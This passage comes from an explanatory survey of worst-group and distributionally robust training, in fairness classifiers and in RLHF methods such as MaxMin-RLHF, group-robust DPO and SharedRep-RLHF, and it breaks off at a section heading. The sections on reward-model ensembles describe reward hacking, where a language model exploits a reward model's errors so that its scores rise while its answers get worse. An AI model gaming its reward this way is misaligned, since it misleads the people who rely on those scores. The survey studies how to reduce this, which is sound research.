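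*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) applies a similar combination to models that predict the time until an event such as death. The method drops the cases with the highest loss as possible outliers and computes a weighted CVaR on the rest. A patient who died much earlier than predicted could have the same loss as one whose date of death was mistyped, so ranking cases by loss cannot distinguish them.

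### Restricting the adversary to identifiable regions

In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) use the recorded data as well as the loss. They expect members of a neglected group to have something in common in that data, even if nobody recorded the group itself. For example, postcodes often correlate with race. Random errors in the labels, by contrast, should be scattered across the data.

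In adversarially reweighted learning, a second model acts as an adversary. It looks at a case's input and correct label and returns a score between 0 and 1, and the case's weight in training is

1 + (score / average score).

The adversary learns to give high weights to cases where the main model has high losses, while the main model learns to lower the weighted loss. Every case keeps a weight of at least 1. A simple adversary cannot raise one case's weight without raising those of similar cases, so it has to find regions where errors are common. A more complex adversary can find smaller regions but may also pick out noise. A linear adversary worked best on the small datasets in the paper.

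Lahoti and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The table gives the lowest AUC for any protected group, averaged over ten runs. The datasets cover incomes (Adult), law students (LSAC) and rearrests (COMPAS). The researchers tuned the chi-squared method in two ways, and the table gives the better result.

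| | ERM | Chi-squared method | Adversarial reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

Adversarial reweighting beat the chi-squared method on all three datasets, but its gains over ERM were small, and on COMPAS its worst group did slightly worse than under ERM. Its best result was on Adult, where the smallest group's AUC rose from 0.875 to 0.942. On Adult and LSAC, it had a higher worst-group AUC than weighting cases by the inverse of their group's size, which, unlike adversarial reweighting, requires group labels.

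The paper suggests that COMPAS was difficult because the groups were harder to identify. A linear model could predict race from the other data with 90% accuracy on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 61% on COMPAS. These figures are hard to compare without knowing the groups' sizes, since a model that always guesses the largest group can also be highly accurate.

When Lahoti and colleagues reversed labels at random in the Adult data, adversarial reweighting and the chi-squared method did about equally well for women until 20% of the labels were wrong. Beyond that, the chi-squared method, which they had set to protect any group with at least a fifth of the population, did much worse. Adversarial reweighting also lost accuracy as the noise increased. But random errors are the easiest kind for it to ignore. If clerks had recorded the wrong outcome mostly for people from one district, or an attacker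 had planted false cases about them, the adversary could find the region where the errors clustered.

Identifiability helps separate minorities from noise, but it doesn't determine which groups have a claim to protection. A badly served group is just as badly served when no linear function of the recorded data can identify its members. Lahoti and colleagues accept that they can guarantee nothing for a group that can't be detected from the other data.

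### Worst-case fairness for a group of given size

Methods based on the smallest group's share need an estimate of that share. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking people in a way that protects their privacy. Each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she says truthfully whether she belongs to the group. If it lands heads, she tosses again and answers yes or no according to the second toss. Nobody can tell from a single answer whether that person belongs, but the group's share can still be estimated. If 35% of people answer yes, the estimate is 2 × 0.35 − 0.5 = 20%.

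For a given share of cases, Li and colleagues try to lower the average loss of the worst fraction of that size, as CVaR does, but they give more weight to a case if changing the model to predict that case better would also reduce the losses of the worst fraction. Cases with moderate losses can therefore have high weights, and a case with a high loss may have almost none if the model cannot learn to predict it.

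They compared the accuracy of four such methods on the worst-served of four demographic groups. The comparison also included the minimax Pareto method of Martinez and colleagues, which uses the true group labels. Blind Pareto fairness is a version of that method that replaces the labels with the smallest share of the population a group may make up, and it gives every case at least a minimum weight.

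| | Adult | Law school | COMPAS | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of smallest group | 4.8% | 2.7% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Chi-squared method | 69.7% | 56.1% | 47.7% | 45.9% |
| CVaR | 69.9% | 57.1% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| Blind Pareto fairness | 76.9% | 75.9% | 56.4% | 90.3% |
| Li and colleagues' method | 79.8% | 77.4% | 64.6% | 91.1% |
| Minimax Pareto, with labels | 81.2% | 78.7% | 63.9% | 91.6% |

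The best methods that did not use group labels performed almost as well as the one that did. But Li and colleagues did not compare them with ordinary training (ERM), so the comparison does not show whether any of the methods did better than ERM on the worst group.

The two oldest methods did badly on every dataset. On Adult, their average accuracy was about 75% to 76%, roughly what a classifier would get by predicting a low income for everyone. Li and colleagues blame the large radius that the chi-squared method uses when the smallest share is low. For Adult, Hashimoto and colleagues' formula gives a radius of about 397, although 20 would be enough. An oversized radius cannot be the whole explanation, because CVaR has the tightest possible bound and did no better on Adult. CVaR probably did badly mainly because it learns from less than 5% of the cases at a time. Lokhande and colleagues criticize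 training only on high losses for the same reason.

Li and colleagues also tested a way of removing outliers that compares how each case would change the model and discards cases whose changes are unlike any others. On COMPAS and CelebA, this version did better than DORO and slightly better than adversarial reweighting. It can keep a minority whose members have similar problems, which a ranking by loss might discard, but it would still discard a person whose problem nobody else shares.

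### Whether outliers may be discarded

If the goal is robustness, whether to discard an outlier depends on what the operator expects after release. She can leave out a case if she expects few like it, or if its label is wrong and fitting it would make her predictions worse. It doesn't matter to her whether the case involves a person. If she mistakenly discards 1% of her real cases, and their losses are at most 1, she can understate her expected loss by at most 0.01, as long as the mix of cases stays the same. She should worry more if such cases might grow from 1% to 20% of the mix.

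The fairness reading gives a designer less room to discard cases, because it requires evidence that the record is false. The loss on a false label does not measure how badly the model serves anyone. If a court recorded an arrest against the wrong man, a model that predicts no arrest is right about him. Cases that an attacker invented do not describe real people. A designer who cares about fairness can discard both kinds of case once there is evidence that they are false. A high loss is not enough evidence, because the people the model serves worst would also have high losses. Being unusual is not enough either, so a rater's disagreement with everyone else does not by itself show that the rater's judgments are false.

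She could look for that evidence by having someone check a sample of the discarded cases against their original sources. If most of the records are correct, she is discarding real people, and the accuracy she gains for the remaining groups comes from leaving those people out.

Hashimoto and colleagues warn that their method is unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as classifiers for loans, criminality or admissions. The "minority" it protects is whichever cases have the highest losses, and these may differ from the demographic groups known to have suffered from historical and social bias. They add that fairness is a causal question, and that a method based only on observed losses can control limited aspects of it. Duchi and Namkoong (also a co-author of the first paper) are more optimistic about the same family of methods, and list criminal justice and credit among the areas where good performance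 on hard cases matters.

The warning still holds after the later experiments. Zhai, Lahoti, Li and their colleagues all tested their methods on the COMPAS rearrest data, where their results were among their weakest. They could measure worst-group accuracy only because the datasets they used include race and sex. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that an operator without such labels would struggle to tell whether the method had helped anyone.

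## Training language models for the worst-served group of raters

Companies train chatbots partly on the judgments of raters, who see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. If most raters like short answers and a minority like detailed ones, ordinary training tends to produce a chatbot that gives everyone short answers. Since 2024, several research teams have adapted the worst-group objective to protect such minorities.

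### How raters' choices shape a model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer first trains a language model on examples of good answers, which produces the starting model. This model writes pairs of answers for raters to compare, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns a difference in scores into a probability:

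probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(reward of B − reward of A)).

Equal rewards mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for A means 88%. The developer chooses the reward model that makes the recorded choices most probable. She then trains the language model to maximize

(expected reward of its answers) − β × (divergence from the starting model),

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure described earlier and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

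Pooling everyone's comparisons averages the groups' preferences in proportion to their share of the data. Suppose 80% of raters prefer a short answer to a detailed one with probability 0.9, and the other 20% do so with probability 0.2. The pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, so the short answer's reward is higher by about 1.15. The last step of training, if it reaches its optimum, multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the short answer by e^(1.15/β), which is about 100,000 when β is 0.1. The minority's choices reduce the reward difference but have almost no effect on the answers. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call this amplification of the majority's views preference collapse.

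Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a reward model trained on pooled data must differ from a group's own reward model by at least some minimum amount. The more distinctive the group's preferences and the smaller its share of the data, the larger this minimum is. With two groups, it is four times as large for a 20% minority as for an 80% majority. They derive a similar minimum for the gap between the final language model and the best model for that group alone, and call this an impossibility result.

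That gap is the group's regret. If two groups want different answers, any single model, even one trained for the worst-off group, has some regret for at least one of them. The theorem helps explain why pooling favours the majority, but it doesn't show that the worst-group objective is the right remedy.

### Maximizing the lowest reward

The method of Chakraborty and colleagues first sorts the raters into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each rater to the reward model that makes her choices most probable, refits each reward model to its own raters, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. It then trains one language model for all the clusters. At each step it finds the cluster with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the model to raise that reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. *MPO* (2025) notes that training on a weighted sum of the groups'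 rewards, with the worst possible weights, gives the same objective.

Their stated motive is fairness, and they cite the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which is maximin applied to people's utilities. To follow this rule, a designer has to compare rewards between groups, but raters' choices do not provide enough information to do that.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The first group prefers A 88% of the time, so its reward for A is 2 higher than for B. The second group prefers B 73% of the time, so its reward for B is 1 higher than for A. If each group's less preferred answer has a reward of zero and the model gives A with probability p, the groups' expected rewards are 2p and 1 − p. Without the penalty, the lower of the two is highest when p is 1/3.

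Adding 3 to both of the second group's rewards leaves the predicted choices the same, because they depend only on differences between rewards. But the second group's expected reward becomes 4 − p, which is always above the first group's, so the method gives A every time. Both sets of rewards fit the comparisons equally well, so the comparisons cannot show which group is worse off. A designer has to choose a zero point for each group, such as the average reward of the starting model's answers. Like the baseline in the bargaining approach, this choice needs a moral defence.

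Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write movie reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones, with a sentiment classifier and a measure of length supplying the preferences. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The conflict was easy to resolve because length did not affect the majority's preferences and sentiment did not affect the minority's.

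The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated the raters, using written descriptions of what each group liked. After four rounds, the clustering put every rater in the correct group. In one test of a reward model trained on pooled ratings, accuracy on the second group's choices fell from 70% when the groups were the same size to 42% when the first group was ten times as large.

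GPT-4 also judged the trained models. The table shows how often it preferred their answers to those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's standards, for three pairs of groups. In the last column, the second group in each pair is the minority.

| | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, first group | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Pair 1, second group | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
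| Pair 2, first group | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Pair 2, second group | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Pair 3, first group | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Pair 3, second group | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beats lopsided pooling by 10 to 15 points for the second group. But Chakraborty and colleagues seem to have trained it on equal numbers of raters from both groups, so the fairer comparison is with the middle column, where the second group gains only 2 to 8 points. The test used 50 prompts, so its win rates are typically off by about seven points. The results are good evidence that lopsided pooling harms a minority, but much weaker evidence that maximizing the lowest reward is better than balancing the data.

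### Minimizing the worst preference loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the maximum to a different quantity. They build on direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. This is possible because the best language model for a given reward function reveals the differences in reward. For two answers to the same prompt, the difference equals the difference in

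β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model).

The developer can put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model to predict the raters' choices, using cross-entropy loss. Ramesh and colleagues minimize the largest average loss of any group. Their algorithm uses the exponential weight update described earlier, with a correction for how much data each group supplies.

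Ramesh and colleagues give both fairness and robustness as reasons for minimizing the worst group's loss. They also suggest treating topics such as mathematics and physics as the groups, in which case only the robustness reason applies.

The example with answers A and B shows how this objective differs from maximizing the lowest reward. If the model doesn't know which group a user belongs to, the worst group's preference loss is lowest when the model predicts a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. Both groups then have a loss of 0.69, and any other prediction would raise the loss for one of them. Under direct preference optimization, a prediction of 50% keeps the relative chances of A and B the same as in the starting model. If the starting model gave A 90% of the time, the trained model still does, whereas a model trained to maximize the lowest reward gives A a third of the time.

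Adding a constant to one group's rewards does not change this loss, because the constant cancels. That is an advantage, but the loss measures how well the model predicts a group's choices, not how much the group likes the answers it gets. Raters who choose almost at random have a high loss under any model, as patients with uninformative tests do, even though these raters may hardly care which answer they receive.

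Ramesh and colleagues avoid the conflict over A and B by naming the group in the prompt, so the model can learn to give each group different answers. Because the model no longer has to compromise between groups, they can prove that maximizing the lowest penalized reward leads to the same loss as their own objective. Singh and colleagues' theorem suggests that, in this setting, worst-group training will help mainly when the model's flexibility, data or training time is limited. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

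They first tested the method on 300 artificial comparisons from two artificial groups. Over 20 runs, it had a lower worst-group loss than both ordinary training and weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. Its advantage over inverse weighting was smaller when the groups differed only in size.

They then used real people's answers to multiple-choice survey questions in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. The preferred answer was the country's most popular option, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. They trained Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, using a variant of the loss that discourages extreme certainty. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-group loss, a higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between countries than the ordinary version.

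The two worst-served groups were the second and the fifth. If the numbering follows the paper's order of countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan supplied the most data. The starting model already did badly on both, so the worst-served group is not always the one with the fewest raters. However, the survey's respondents were not rating a chatbot's answers, and using only each country's most popular option removes disagreement within that country. If 55% of Egyptians chose one option and 45% another, the training data would record only the first as Egypt's preference.

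### Groups with few raters

MaxMin-RLHF is meant to protect minorities, but it has a serious limitation when the minority is small, because a group's reward model needs enough comparisons to be reliable and a small minority supplies few. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the movie-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that the two groups did roughly equally well under MaxMin-RLHF only once the minority reached about 20%.

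Their solution is to let the groups share part of the reward model. A shared layer, trained on everyone's comparisons, learns features such as whether an answer is short or correct. Each group has its own weights for combining those features. Training the language model still maximizes the lowest of the groups' estimated rewards.

The theory behind this method has gaps. Mukherjee and colleagues claim that the error in every group's rewards shrinks as the whole dataset grows, whatever the group's share of the data. But a group's own weights can be learned only from that group's comparisons, so those weights cannot be reliable for a group with almost no raters. The paper's estimate of how much data the method needs also relies on a lemma that the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal answers vary most. The lemma does not hold for rewards in general, because adding a constant to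 a group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward without changing any group's ideal answers.

The method's main test is therefore experimental. In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved school mathematics problems. Both simulated groups wanted correct solutions, but the majority wanted them brief and the minority wanted detailed, question-led reasoning. The table shows the minority's average score, calculated automatically. A model trained on the true scores reached 0.415.

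| Minority's share | MaxMin-RLHF | SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped small minorities but slightly hurt larger ones. When the minority's share was 15%, MaxMin-RLHF had the higher score for both groups. At 20%, its higher minority score came at the majority's expense, which is how Mukherjee and colleagues explain both results. MaxMin-RLHF also did worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which suggests that results can vary considerably between training runs. On movie reviews, SharedRep-RLHF improved the minority's score at every share tested, including an increase from 0.590 to 0.687 when the minority was 1%.

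A third experiment used dialogues with a chatbot. The majority valued harmlessness more than helpfulness, and the minority valued only helpfulness. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasize the minority's gain and a small rise in the majority's win rate. However, they set out to maximize the average score of the worst-off group, which here was the majority, and that score fell.

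In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) examine only the reward model. They argue that training is procedurally unfair if it fails to preserve groups' distinct preferences. Their data consists of 971 comparisons by 60 simulated raters, of whom 20 prefer concise answers, 20 prefer detailed ones and 20 prefer technical ones. They compare a pooled reward model with separate models for three clusters.

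Separate models raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and reduced the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. But the pooled model was a very weak baseline, since random guessing would get 50% of these choices right. The paper calls one group the majority and the other two minorities, although all three had the same number of raters, so the results show little about how a group's size affects its influence. The experiment also didn't include a worst-group step or train a language model. It supports fitting separate reward models when raters disagree, but doesn't test how to combine them.

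### Evidence from real raters

None of these four studies asked people to judge the trained models' answers, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters. Only Ramesh and colleagues used real people's opinions. Researchers designed the other groups of raters to be clearly defined and internally consistent.

Members of real groups often disagree with each other. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who judged answers to prompts about gender. When several people rated the same answer, they disagreed about 85% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity was 0.33 among conservatives, 0.39 among liberals, 0.35 among white raters and 0.44 among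 Black raters. A reward model for conservatives would therefore average over much disagreement, just as a pooled model does.

Ali and colleagues trained a separate model on each group's ratings, and the models improved by different amounts. On emotional awareness, training on ratings from liberal participants produced 5.0 percentage points more improvement than training on ratings from conservative participants, and ratings from white participants produced 4.7 points more than ratings from Black participants. On toxicity, ratings from female participants produced 3.4 points more improvement than ratings from male participants. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing the ratings with a majority vote. Because each model was trained on one group's ratings, the experiment doesn't show whether a worst-group objective would produce a good compromise between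 groups.

Halpern and colleagues object to sorting raters into groups at all. People with the same recorded traits can disagree sharply, and a person's preferences may change with the context. They also point out that hidden groups can't be recovered once a dataset no longer records who made each choice. Suppose half the raters prefer A to B and half prefer C to D. The people who prefer A might be the same ones who prefer C, or they might all prefer D. The totals would be the same in both cases, even though the groups differ. MaxMin-RLHF can therefore cluster raters only if the data identifies which choices came from the same person.

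Many datasets lack the information needed to group raters. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that Anthropic's widely used data on helpfulness and harmlessness has no demographic labels. The PRISM dataset is an exception because it links the ratings of 1,500 people in 75 countries to their demographic details and stated values (*PRISM-X*, 2026).

Researchers have used PRISM to try other ways of representing minorities. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) selects raters by lottery (sortition) and compares training on them with training on everyone. This changes how much each group counts without giving priority to the worst-served one. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses 500 choices by African raters aged 18 to 24 to train a simple classifier to predict what they would choose in the rest of the dataset. The study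 measured success by how closely the language model's answers resembled ones the group had preferred, which the paper describes as an imperfect substitute for asking people.

Even good information about raters may not be enough. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that standard training on PRISM struggled to learn some differences in values because the answers in the dataset were too similar. An automatic judge supplied the preferences in that experiment, so disagreement among human raters was not the cause. If both answers to a prompt reflect the majority's values, a minority rater's choice between them doesn't show what answer she would have preferred, and changing the group weights won't reveal it.

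## Whether raters are sources of evidence or people with claims

A developer who knows how every group of raters scores every answer still has to combine the scores, and the right way depends on why she asked the raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters *extend* the designers' judgment if their job is to answer as the designers would. They supply *evidence* if their judgments help the designers find something out, such as whether an answer is true or whether a community finds it offensive. They have *authority* if the designers should follow their judgments because of who the raters are, usually a representative sample of the public.

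Coyne's main example of extension is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022. Its developers said they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants for rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under extension, disagreement among raters counts only as error, and no group of raters can complain if the designers overrule it. Maximin over groups of raters therefore has no role under this view.

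People can have a claim on a model without having authority over it. A patient has a claim to good medical advice from a chatbot, but she does not decide the correct dose. The fairness reading requires only that people have such claims. Ratings are still evidence on this reading, but each group's ratings are evidence of how well the model serves that group. Coyne places the method of Ramesh and colleagues under the authority model because they defend it in egalitarian terms, though he grants that it could also fit the evidence model. Their aim of equitable performance for every group seems closer to a claim to good service than to a right to decide.

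### Two outputs and three groups

Suppose three groups of raters score two outputs from 0 to 1.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| Output B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 |

If the scores are equally reliable, unbiased measurements of one quality, such as factual accuracy, the mean is the natural estimate of that quality, and it favours A. The evidence is weak, because A's average lead of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.2, but the lowest score still has no special importance.

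If the scores instead record how well each output serves each group, maximin favours B. Output A serves the third group badly, and the other groups' high scores do not benefit that group's members.

A cautious designer could also choose B without thinking that anyone has a claim. She might believe there is only one quality to measure and suspect that only one of the groups can judge it, without knowing which. A's quality could then be as low as 0.2, while B's is at least 0.5. This is the robustness reading, and the uncertainty set is the three groups that might be right.

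Evidence about the groups' competence could change this designer's mind. If p is the probability that the third group is right, the expected quality is 0.9 − 0.7p for A and 0.6 − 0.1p for B, so A is better if p is below a half. Someone who chose B for the third group's sake would not change her choice if she learned p, because she did not assume that the groups were judging the same thing.

### Whether more data should shrink the disagreement

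If all the groups measure one quality without bias, their average scores should converge as the developer collects more ratings. Suppose a single rater is typically wrong by 0.3. The average of 100 independent raters is then typically wrong by 0.03. If two such groups average 0.9 and 0.2, either at least one group is biased or the groups are scoring different things.

On the fairness reading, more data make each group's score more precise, but the scores need not converge. A lasting gap may mean only that the output suits some people better than others. Coyne therefore thinks agreement between raters is a sensible check on their work when they judge facts, but not when they represent a population with different views.

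Agreement does not prove that raters are right either. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study panels of automated judges, but their arithmetic also applies to people. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the mean of their scores is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of such judges is worth more than two.

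If all the judges make the same error, the developer cannot detect it from their scores. The scores would be the same if an output's true quality were 0.2 lower and every judge overrated it by 0.2 more. The developer needs an outside check, such as a verified answer.

### Dropping, weighting and splitting groups

A developer who treats raters as sources of evidence can test them on questions with known answers, drop those who do badly and give more weight to those who do well. If the groups' errors are independent, the most accurate average weights each group by the inverse of its error variance. That average would favour B if the third group's variance were less than half the variance of each of the other groups.

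A minority can therefore prevail because it knows more. Suppose one output in ten contains a coded insult, which the third group recognizes 90% of the time and each of the other two groups 10% of the time. Each group also reports an insult in 1% of harmless outputs. If the groups judge independently and only the third reports an insult, there is an 89% chance that the output contains one, even though the vote is two to one against. Coyne similarly argues that when raters supply evidence about harm, a wide range of raters matters more than a proportional sample, because outsiders may not anticipate a harm.

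On the fairness reading, accuracy does not determine how much a group counts. A developer who gives every person's benefit equal weight should weight groups by their share of the population, and one who gives priority to the worst-off should give their losses extra weight. Neither developer has a reason to give a group less weight because its members disagree with everyone else. Coyne thinks it makes little sense to treat raters as legitimate stakeholders and then remove them for disagreeing.

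She can still discard a rating that does not express the rater's view, for example because he clicked at random. But he still has a claim, so she should ask him again or ask someone else in his group. If she dropped the third group's ratings, the lowest remaining score would be 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B. Maximin would switch to A, although A would serve the third group as badly as before.

Splitting a group can also change the choice. If the developer divides the third group into two halves with identical scores and averages all four groups equally, both outputs have a mean of 0.55 and A loses its lead. On the evidence reading this is a mistake, because she has counted the same raters twice. She can avoid it by weighting each half by its number of raters.

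Maximin is unaffected if the two halves have the same scores. If their scores differ, the choice can change, as in the earlier example of the divided minority.

### Taking the minimum over an ensemble

Some developers try to prevent overoptimization, in which a language model learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes, so its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. They take the minimum score across several reward models trained on the same raters, which can look like maximin over groups.

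Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the data. Scoring an answer by the lowest of the five rewards overrates it only if all five models do. The researchers used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences.

In one test they generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. When the score was the minimum of the five rewards, they found no overoptimization. Ensembles improved the final answers by up to about 30% compared with single reward models, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Averaging the rewards also helped, but led to overoptimization when some labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum reduced overoptimization,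 but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The five reward models all estimate one standard, so the spread between them reflects estimation error rather than differences between people. Coste and colleagues simulated human disagreement by reversing a quarter of the labels at random, which assumes that disagreement is noise. If a quarter of the raters had instead consistently preferred another kind of answer, all five models would probably have learned the majority's preference from the pooled data. Even the lowest of the five rewards could then be high for an answer the minority disliked.

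Later work shows that ensembles can fail at their own task too. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, a 2026 study, trained a language model on school mathematics problems, using the average judgment of four language models as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The study used an average, so it does not show how the minimum would have performed. But if every judge overrates an answer, the lowest score will be too high as well. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2023 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembling does not remove errors that reward models share.

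They also calculate how much a search for high scores can exploit such errors. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of K answers, and very large errors are rare enough, the panel's mean overstates the quality of that answer on average by at most

b + √(2v ln K),

where b is the panel's average bias on the prompt and v measures how widely the error in its mean varies between answers. Increasing K from 10 to 10,000 doubles the second term. A shared error that hardly matters when a panel grades a few answers can therefore matter a great deal when a model searches for high scores.

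### Mixing caution with priority for the worst-off

A developer may want to be cautious about uncertain estimates and also prioritize the worst-off group. Combining these aims in one formula can produce a choice that neither clearly supports. Suppose there are now two groups, whose scores for the two outputs are estimates with error margins.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Lowest estimate | Lowest after subtracting the margin |
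|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.70 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Output B | 0.55 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Maximin on the estimates themselves selects A, which has the higher estimate for both groups. If one margin is first subtracted from each estimate, maximin selects B, by 0.45 to 0.40. Yet if the margins are standard errors and the errors are independent and roughly normal, A has about a 69% chance of being better for the second group.

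The developer might still choose B to spare the second group a risk, and its members might agree if a score of 0.40 would seriously harm them. But she should defend that choice as avoiding risk on their behalf, not as giving priority to the worst-off, because the best estimate is that B would leave them worse off. She could also reduce the uncertainty by recruiting more raters from the second group. With two and a half times as many and the same estimates, the group's values after subtracting the margin would be about 0.474 for A and 0.468 for B, and the formula would select A.

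The theory behind SharedRep-RLHF combines the two aims. Mukherjee and colleagues define a pessimistic reward for each group, the lowest reward consistent with its data. When each group has its own reward model, the margin of error is roughly proportional to 1/√n for n comparisons, so a group with a hundredth of the data has ten times the margin. Taking the lowest of these rewards could make a small group appear worst off simply because few of its members supplied ratings.

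Their final algorithm avoids this by subtracting the same penalty from every group's estimated reward. The penalty depends on how well the pooled data cover the answers a model gives, so it can change which model the algorithm selects, but not which group appears worst off under a given model. However, a shared penalty understates the uncertainty for a tiny group, whose own weights depend on very few comparisons.

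### Exaggerated complaints

If the worst-off group determines the choice, other groups have an incentive to appear badly off. In the example with three groups, the first group prefers A. If its raters report 0.1 for B instead of their true score of 0.6, the lowest score is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B. Maximin then selects A because of the false report, at the expense of the group that is really worst off.

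Groups can also manipulate the mean. If the third group reports 0 for A and 1 for B, the means become 0.60 and 0.73, so B wins.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a method strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting her preferences. They prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor a method that maximizes average welfare is strategyproof. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the second method's result almost arbitrarily bad.

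They also show that this is hard to avoid. Without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for k raters achieves at most 1/k of the highest possible average welfare in the worst case. The proof treats training as an election and uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one voter or choose between only two fixed options.

Their remedy assumes the model can adjust each feature of its answers, such as length or politeness, independently of the others. For each feature, the developer takes the median of the raters' estimated preferences, with an allowance for estimation error. Raters can then gain little by misreporting, and average welfare approaches its maximum as the number of raters and the amount of data from each grow.

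In the three-group example, the median score is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, and the third group cannot change either figure, whether it is exaggerating or has a genuine complaint. A median is therefore an odd choice for someone who wants to protect a minority.

A developer who uses raters as evidence can reduce the incentive to exaggerate by choosing raters with no stake in the outcome. A developer who adopts the fairness reading cannot do this, because the raters' stake is the reason they matter. She would do better to look for evidence of their losses that they do not control, such as how often they complete a task with the model's help.

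### Changes of reward scale

Some raters give higher scores than others, and a developer might correct for this by subtracting each group's average score from its scores. In the three-group example, the third group's scores become −0.15 for A and 0.15 for B, and the other two groups' scores become 0.15 for A and −0.15 for B. Both outputs now have a lowest score of −0.15, so maximin no longer favours B. A's mean is still 0.1 higher than B's, because subtracting a constant from a group's scores lowers both means equally. Averaging and maximin both require a difference of 0.1 to mean the same for every group, but maximin also requires a score of 0.5 to mean the same.

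On the evidence reading, the developer can set the scale by comparing scores with a common standard on separate data, as Afrin and Shihab recommend. On the fairness reading, there may be no such standard. The third group might score everything low because the model serves it badly, and subtracting the group's average would then remove that complaint from the data.

The choice of scale can even determine whether raters gain by exaggerating. In the earlier example of two groups with opposite preferences between answers A and B, maximin gave A a third of the time when each group's less preferred answer had a reward of zero. If the second group's raters exaggerate by choosing B 99% of the time instead of 73%, their reward for B rises from 1 to 4.6. They appear better off, so the model gives A 70% of the time, which is worse for them. If each group's *preferred* answer has a reward of zero instead,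 the same exaggeration makes them appear worse off and helps them by reducing A's share from 67% to 30%.

### Ratings that are not stable preferences

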